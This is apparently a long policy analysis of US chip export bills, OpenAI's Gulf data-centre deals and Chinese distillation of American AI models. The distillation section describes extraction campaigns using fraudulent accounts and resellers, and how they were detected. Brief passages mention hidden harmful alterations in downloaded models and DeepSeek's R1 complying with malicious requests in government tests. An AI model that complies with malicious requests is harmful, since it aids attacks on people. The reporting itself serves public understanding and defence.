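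One of those groups, the Information Technology Industry Council, includes Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. On 3 September it led a letter to congressional leaders opposing MATCH and the Chip Security Act, a separate bill on tracking chips after export. OpenAI's membership is surprising for a model developer, but it is weak evidence of the company's own view, since a trade group can take positions that some members do not share. The lobbying differed from bill to bill, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website.

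### What MATCH would stop China from buying

The AI Overwatch Act covers finished chips, while the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) covers the machines China needs to make its own. Its most important target is immersion lithography, a market ASML dominates.

Immersion machines are the most advanced type of DUV machine. A thin layer of water between the final lens and the wafer lets the light form finer patterns. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, but they can expose each wafer several times in an immersion machine to print details too small for a single exposure. The process is slower and produces more defects, but they can use it to make AI chips.

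ASML currently needs a licence only to ship its more advanced immersion machines. The bill would ban exports of all its immersion machines to China, van Gerven (2026) explains in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. It would also write existing American controls on chipmaking equipment into law.

ASML is Dutch, and its main Japanese counterpart, Tokyo Electron, makes other chipmaking equipment, so the United States would first give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If Trump signs the defence bill in late December, that deadline will fall in May 2027. If the governments refused, the United States would apply its own controls through the foreign direct product rule, as it already does for chips made in Taiwan.

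### The American toolmakers' complaint

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, had about $19 billion in sales in China in 2025, close to a third of their combined revenue. Their machines deposit material on wafers, etch it away and inspect the result. American rules already bar them from supplying or servicing some advanced Chinese factories that their foreign competitors can still serve.

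This is the basis of the industry's argument against unilateral controls. If Lam, an American company, cannot sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron can, the factory still gets its machine and the control does little to slow China. Losing the sale would also leave Lam with less to spend on research and its competitor with more.

MATCH is meant to fix the imbalance by getting other countries to tighten their controls, rather than by relaxing American ones. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) describes the bill's goal as subjecting ASML and Tokyo Electron to the tougher curbs that American companies already face. American toolmakers could benefit from that part of the bill, since they would no longer lose business to foreign competitors at the same factories.

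Equipment makers had more to fear from new restrictions on the whole of China. The version of the MATCH bill introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 would have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures and are made by Lam and Tokyo Electron. The bill alarmed manufacturers in the United States and abroad. Within two weeks its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower version without that ban, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026).

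The revision protected a product that Lam sells but kept the ban on immersion lithography machines. No American company makes these machines, so the main burden remained on ASML. American toolmakers could still lose sales indirectly, because a factory needs lithography, etching and deposition machines. A Chinese company that cannot get enough lithography machines will have less use for new etching tools.

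### ASML's position

ASML declined to comment to Reuters in April, but its finance chief has since argued that the bill would speed up development of Chinese alternatives. According to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. That revenue also includes older machines and servicing, so a ban on immersion machines would put only part of it at risk.

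The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls. Allies have resisted such rules before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

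ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the Netherlands and Japan are less likely to resist the bill this time. Washington has negotiated with them for years, and both have tacitly accepted American enforcement against people who smuggle banned machines through other countries. The bill would also hurt particular companies, whereas European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply.

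Whether ASML's warning about Chinese competition holds depends on the type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although China might struggle to make enough of them. Restricting sales of foreign tools of these types could therefore shift business from Tokyo Electron and Lam to Chinese manufacturers. China has no lithography machine comparable to ASML's. Losing access to ASML's machines could halt China's advanced chipmaking for some years, but it would also motivate Chinese companies to develop their own. ASML's chief executive says they currently lack that motivation.

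### Who repairs the machines

A ban on new chipmaking machines would leave China with those it already owns. They need constant calibration and replacement parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this help, all the machines could stop working within a year. The original bill would have made an American licence for such work almost impossible to get. The revised bill still requires a licence but drops the policy of denying applications.

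ChinaTalk doubts that even a complete ban on servicing would stop Chinese factories. Most of the engineers who do the servicing are Chinese, and they could work for the factories or local contractors instead. Parts would be harder to replace. The laser that an immersion machine uses as its light source wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The bill does not make clear whether they could keep supplying lasers. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute.

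Servicing is also where the American companies' complaint about fairness is strongest, because they have had to give up work that their competitors still do. ChinaTalk says foreign companies earn up to 25% of their income from this work. That seems too high for ASML in 2026, since the company expects less than 25% of its total revenue to come from China.

### Where the bills stand

By July 2026, Overwatch, MATCH and the Chip Security Act were all in a large package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran, and it stalled until after the November elections.

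On 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing began, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December.

The bill includes GAIN AI, AI Overwatch and MATCH, according to Techkoll. As of 9 December 2026, it is before the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and both chambers still have to hold final votes. None of the three measures is law yet, but Bloomberg expects Congress to pass them within days.

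The House and Senate had earlier written separate versions of MATCH. ChinaTalk found them the same in substance, though the Senate offered allies more incentives to cooperate while the House relied more on pressure. The Senate package also shortened Overwatch's Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Both chambers will now vote on the same negotiated text of the defence bill, which keeps the 18-month ban and the 150-day deadline for allies and lets ASML apply for permission to service restricted machines in China.

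Unlike GAIN, these measures have survived the negotiations. If Congress passes them in a final vote, Trump could stop them only by vetoing the entire defence bill. Congressional leaders might still combine the defence bill with a temporary spending bill, which could delay both.

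## OpenAI's "democratic AI" and data centres abroad

The bills before Congress concern what China can buy, but OpenAI's argument about national leadership is mostly about other countries. The company expects them to build their AI on either American or Chinese technology, and wants the US government to help them choose American technology, which it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI's first data centre project abroad is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where hereditary rulers ban political parties.

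### What OpenAI means by the phrase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for "democratic AI" in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He asked for stronger security at AI companies, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a clear policy on commercial diplomacy. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him calling control of AI the "urgent question of our time". Altman also told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". In October 2024, Dario Amodei proposed a similar coalition but placed more emphasis on keeping chips from its adversaries.

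OpenAI defined the term in its March 2025 advice to the White House. Lehane lists three principles:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI as they see fit, within common safety standards;
- preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

None of these requires elections. Under OpenAI's proposed country tiers, a government could qualify for the best treatment by committing to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", which a monarchy could do. An elected government that used AI for mass surveillance would break that commitment.

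Two months later, OpenAI was also using "democratic AI" to refer to who built the AI. A statement of its security terms for foreign projects lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" as one aim. The two meanings can conflict. A government could use an American model to watch its critics, and a Danish hospital could run a Chinese open-weight model under strict privacy law.

### What OpenAI asks of Washington

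Lehane describes export policy in sales terms. His "total addressable market" is every country except China and its few allies, and his "serviceable" market is the countries that prefer to "build AI on democratic rails". He wants the government to move as many countries as possible into the serviceable market. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) points out that OpenAI's huge investments need such expansion to pay off.

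Besides the worldwide ban on Huawei's chips, Lehane wants to keep data centres in favoured countries from using Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". For China itself, he suggests extending export controls to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. That extension would probably have covered Nvidia's H20, which the US government restricted a month later, so OpenAI's position on that chip was close to Anthropic's.

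Lehane bases his case against Chinese models on DeepSeek, which he calls "state-subsidized, state-controlled". He argues that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over users' data and that Beijing could make it alter its models to cause harm. The data risk applies to DeepSeek's own service, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not send any data to China. The risk of harmful alterations applies to downloaded models too, because hidden flaws are hard to find.

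OpenAI also asked for public money. Lehane supports tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund, and government guarantees and purchases of computing power. He warns that hundreds of billions of dollars are available for AI projects and will go to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States is slow, but he gives no source for the figure. Government guarantees are hard to reconcile with the free-market principle. Later, in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal backstop for its borrowing, Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

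Lehane also uses competition with China to support requests that have little to do with exports. He wants federal policy to override state AI laws, and says that if only Chinese developers can train freely on copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over".

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, aiming for ten projects in the first phase. A partner country would get a data centre, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a start-up fund. In return, the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* found that the plan contained a lot of rhetoric and few details.

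The UAE was the first country to sign up. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest such site outside the United States. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, a cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the site could serve up to half the world's population, and that the wider programme is "rooted in democratic values".

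Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion and says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

Nvidia's GB300, one of its newest Blackwell chips, needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. A gigawatt would therefore run about 500,000 GB300s, with the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

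OpenAI's security terms are meant to keep its models under its control at such sites. OpenAI approves everyone who has access to its systems, assesses the risks before deploying each new model, and promises to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. These terms address theft and sabotage. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits their use for persecution and mass surveillance. To enforce those rules against the UAE, OpenAI would have to refuse service to a government that hosts its computers and helps to pay for its American data centres.

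The project has also faced the threat of military attack, which received little attention in the debate over export rules. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE now planned to spread most of the 5 gigawatts across the country and might put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, and OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" on infrastructure and adoption.

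By early December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that commissioning (testing before a site opens) has begun. OpenAI had expected the 200 megawatts, which are 4% of the planned campus, to go live in 2026, and three weeks of the year remain.

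### From Microsoft's licences to open access

Microsoft entered the UAE before OpenAI. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The US and UAE governments backed the agreement, and G42 had already promised to phase out Chinese equipment. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that the Biden and Trump administrations had each licensed it to bring chips into the country.

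The approvals have grown quickly. The table converts each one into H100s by comparing the chips' speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Date | Recipient | American approval | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 7,000 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
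| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| July 2026 | G42 and American companies in the UAE | No licence needed | – |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | 750,000 if all match the GB300 |

G42's first licence alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE* (2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, discusses publicising them.

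The partnership deal with Qatar reserves two-thirds of the chips for data centres that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Its security terms include controls on remote access and checks on customers.

In July 2026 the US government went further and moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries, making it the first Arab state to join (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). The government's reasons included the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*).

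Under the same rule, officials would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks.

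Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a new licence requirement on chips going to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, with an exemption for American companies. The bureau considers these countries more likely to let chips reach China. Brazil elects its government and the UAE does not, so American licensing is not based on whether a country is a democracy.

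### Whether the Gulf would have bought Chinese

Supporters of the Gulf deals reply that these countries will build AI anyway, and will buy from China if America refuses to sell to them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used this argument to defend the deals in 2025. OpenAI makes a milder version of it when it offers countries an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI".

The threat is not very credible for this many chips. Huawei has had to ration its newest chips among Chinese customers, and could hardly have spared the equivalent of more than a million H100s for Abu Dhabi. The UAE's willingness to make concessions also suggests this, since a buyer with a good Chinese alternative would have had less reason to give up its AI ties with China.

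The threat is more credible for models, though selling American chips does not remove it. In September 2025 G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

The Middle East Institute gives a different reason to sell. It describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the country with the most computing power will win, and says the United States needs foreign sites to stay ahead. This argument counts a data centre in Abu Dhabi as American computing power, which is reasonable while American companies run the machines and the host government cooperates. In a serious dispute, that government could seize the building or cut off its power, though it would still need American companies for new chips and models.

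### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic faced the same problem when it needed capital. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

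Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. He distinguished these from purely financial investment, which would give investors a share of the profits without control of any chips. He conceded that the hope of further investment could give such investors some soft power, and proposed to refuse if they asked for more than a financial stake.

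The distinction matters for his argument because Gulf money spent on American data centres adds to the lead he wants democracies to have. OpenAI accepted both the money and a foreign site. But Anthropic is not entirely separate from Gulf computing. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from several developers, including Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX joined a larger one in February 2026.

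Amodei's writing about democracies leading in AI concerns which countries build and control the most powerful systems, so a company can have undemocratic investors and ordinary customers without contradicting him. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI also covers how governments use AI, which makes it harder to reconcile with the company's Gulf partnership. Microsoft's case for investing in G42 relied less on democracy than on security commitments and the backing of the US and UAE governments.

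### Exporting the whole package

The Trump administration has turned the dependence argument into a general export policy. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration says one aim of the American AI Exports Program is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It invited groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. A foreign government could then buy a working system instead of assembling one from several suppliers.

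The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose a first group of 33 and replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for Super Intelligence. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, in which the business software company Salesforce offers its own cloud system and data tools, with AI agents that run on its own models or other developers'.

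American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a list to choose from. The chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, which is close to the commercial diplomacy Altman asked for in 2024. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If Salesforce would have won a contract without help, for example, the programme gives it cheaper financing but doesn't take a customer from China. The number of approved packages is therefore a poor measure of whether the policy works. A better measure would be the number of buyers who chose an American offer over a serious Chinese one.

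### Why European democracies are wary

Some European governments and companies see dependence on American AI itself as the danger. Mistral, a French developer of AI models, has built much of its business on this concern. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that Europe needs its own AI suppliers, and Mistral offers models that customers can run on their own machines. France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025.

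One worry is that American companies remain subject to American law when they operate abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. Another worry is that the US government can cut off foreign customers' access to American AI, as happened in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks.

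OpenAI says its data centres in partner countries will support the "sovereignty" of those countries' data. The centres keep the data nearby, but OpenAI also promises Washington that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its approval. That promise makes the arrangement safer for the United States and leaves a European government dependent on a company that must obey American orders.

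Mistral usually talks about sovereignty or autonomy, while OpenAI talks about democracy. Mistral's terms refer to the buyer's control over the technology, whatever the buyer's form of government, so an Emirati ministry could want that control as much as a French one. Mistral also profits from fear of American suppliers, as OpenAI does from fear of Chinese ones.

Mistral cannot offer complete independence either, because it is building its own data centres around Nvidia's chips, which Washington can restrict wherever they are made. Its largest shareholder after a 2025 funding round was the Dutch company ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make those chips. Europe therefore has some leverage, but turning that into a European supply of advanced AI chips would take many years.

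## Distillation and the closing of American models to Chinese firms

OpenAI wants most of the world to build on American models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. Chinese developers have used the two companies' models anyway, in part to make training data for competing models. Both companies have told the US government that this practice, a form of distillation, threatens American leadership in AI. Chip controls cost the two companies little. They lose sales by turning away Chinese customers, but doing so also protects their main product from imitation.

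### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In the 2015 version, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Shown a picture of a wolf, a teacher might give 80% to "wolf", 19% to "husky" and 1% to "cat". The student can learn from those probabilities that wolves look more like huskies than cats, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone.

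Chatbot customers mostly see only text, so developers now use distillation mainly to produce training data. They send the teacher many prompts, discard its bad answers, and adjust the student's parameters to make it more likely to give the good ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes a small project of this kind. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further.

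A teacher can also grade the student's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. The student then improves without copying any of the teacher's answers.

Distillation does not copy the teacher model's parameters, so a developer still needs a model to start from and chips to train it.

Distillation is lawful and common. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics regularly distil commercial models for research. But a company's terms of service are a contract and can forbid what the law allows. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless it gives permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the company can close the account or sue. Toner thinks distillation could also count as theft of trade secrets if it recreates a competitor's training data. Anthropic's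 2028 paper asks policymakers to make clear that distillation by Chinese developers is illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in excluded countries. This includes any company, wherever it is based, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

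Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. The subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving China's armed forces. They could also distil Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies, a concern that is at least partly commercial.

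An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's leaders wanted to limit military and intelligence use, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million, for example, would have been 5%. The ban on China-controlled firms was therefore expensive in the short term, but it makes more commercial sense over a longer period if it slows competitors.

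The rule also depends on customers telling the truth about who owns them.

### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. In it, the company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

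Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
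| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, since the Shanghai researchers needed fewer than 11,000 examples for their project. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such explanations are useful for training a model to reason because they show how to reach an answer.

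Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a fast change across a large network of accounts suggests central control, although an ordinary customer might also switch to a better model.

On average, each fraudulent account made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. Resellers made these patterns harder to find. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

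Anthropic published its totals, an outline of its methods and one approximate example of a prompt. It did not publish the logs or account records that outsiders would need to count the exchanges themselves or check who made them. It said it had shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that some of those companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Google has reported similar campaigns. Toner says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but this does not confirm Anthropic's totals, which depend on how it separated distillation from ordinary use.

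None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### The September 2026 advisory and China's response

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams.

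If the agencies are right, Anthropic's restrictions did not stop distillation. The agencies date MiniMax's distillation of Claude to late 2025, after the ownership rule. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June 2026, four months after announcing stronger defences.

Some of the dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but those three came out in August and September 2025. Most of the others on the list also came out after the original V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek could have distilled OpenAI's older models for the originals, but the newer models on the list are not evidence that it did. This matters because the agencies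 also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Worse answers would be less useful as training data, but customers flagged by mistake would also get them, without knowing why. Toner warns that stricter measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate users and could make American companies less competitive.

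China's government responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. The advisory does give specific models, methods and dates, though these are still allegations.

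The charge of a double standard is partly about what American companies do with Chinese models. In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in both directions, with American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. But using a model that its owner offers for download is different from opening false accounts on a closed service, even if both save the borrower work.

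In private, Chinese officials were slightly more flexible. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official cited by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure the data's effect on their models. To measure that effect, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the distilled data and one without, and compare their scores. Outsiders can't do this for DeepSeek or Moonshot because they don't have the companies' training data.

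An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was probably not the only factor or even the main one, though she said public information did not show how significant it was. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China the same month, said distillation can improve models only so far and that Chinese developers' published research shows genuine innovation.

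Distillation probably matters most in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly sees a lack of high-quality labelled data as China's main weakness in those stages, and an American model's answers are a cheap substitute for such data. Even if it used distillation, DeepSeek would still have had to design V3 and train it on vast amounts of ordinary text. Distillation could therefore explain much of a model's skill at certain tasks, but not most of the work of building it.

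Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

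### From breach of contract to national security

Anthropic accuses the developers of breaking its terms and regional restrictions, which is a dispute between a company and its users. Others soon described the conduct more strongly. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) described OpenAI's complaint as one of theft. The State Department then ordered its diplomats to raise the issue worldwide, according to a Reuters report cited in a critical commentary from Fudan University. The commentary predicts that future export controls and sanctions will target models and algorithms more directly.

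Anthropic makes two national security arguments against distillation. The first is that it gives foreign armed forces and intelligence services dangerous abilities without the safeguards that American companies build in. The second is that it undermines chip controls, because people see Chinese models improving and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed.

The argument about chips is less straightforward than Anthropic suggests. When a Chinese developer queries Claude, the computing happens on chips that Anthropic rents, so controls on sales to China don't limit that step, though they do limit how fast the developer can train a student model on the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Chip controls may therefore make distillation more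 attractive while limiting what developers can do with it. If Chinese progress depends heavily on the outputs of American models, checking who opens accounts could slow it more than another restriction on chips.

### Copyright, prices and missing safeguards

American developers are in a weak position to complain about copying, because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. OpenAI, which the New York Times is suing for copyright infringement, has asked the White House to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material.

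The cases differ legally. Most authors whose work went into these models had no contract with the developers, whereas anyone who opens a Claude account accepts Anthropic's terms. An American judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, though keeping pirated copies was not. These differences do little to answer the moral objection, because authors complain, as OpenAI and Anthropic do about DeepSeek, that a company has used their work to make competing products.

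Distillation could also force the companies to lower their prices. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model, and an imitator uses its outputs to train one nearly as good for $200 million. If each expects a billion paid uses, the developer must charge $1 per use on top of running costs to recover its spending, while the imitator needs to charge only 20 cents. Customers benefit from the cheaper model, but investors may be less willing to fund the next $1 billion one. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar argument in an April 2026 memo, warning that distilled products which seem comparable on some tests could undermine the American market at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

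The same measures can protect both a company's prices and the public, so the commercial motive does not settle whether the danger is real. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who collects only Claude's answers to coding questions trains the new model on examples of good code but none of Claude refusing to help with a cyberattack. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with far more malicious requests than American models did, but the tests did not show that distillation was the reason. A developer that made its own training data and neglected safety would get similar results.

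A Chinese developer can also add its own safeguards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to avoid censored subjects. DeepSeek was therefore willing to put effort into restricting its models' answers, though this is little evidence of how they handle requests for help with weapons or malware.

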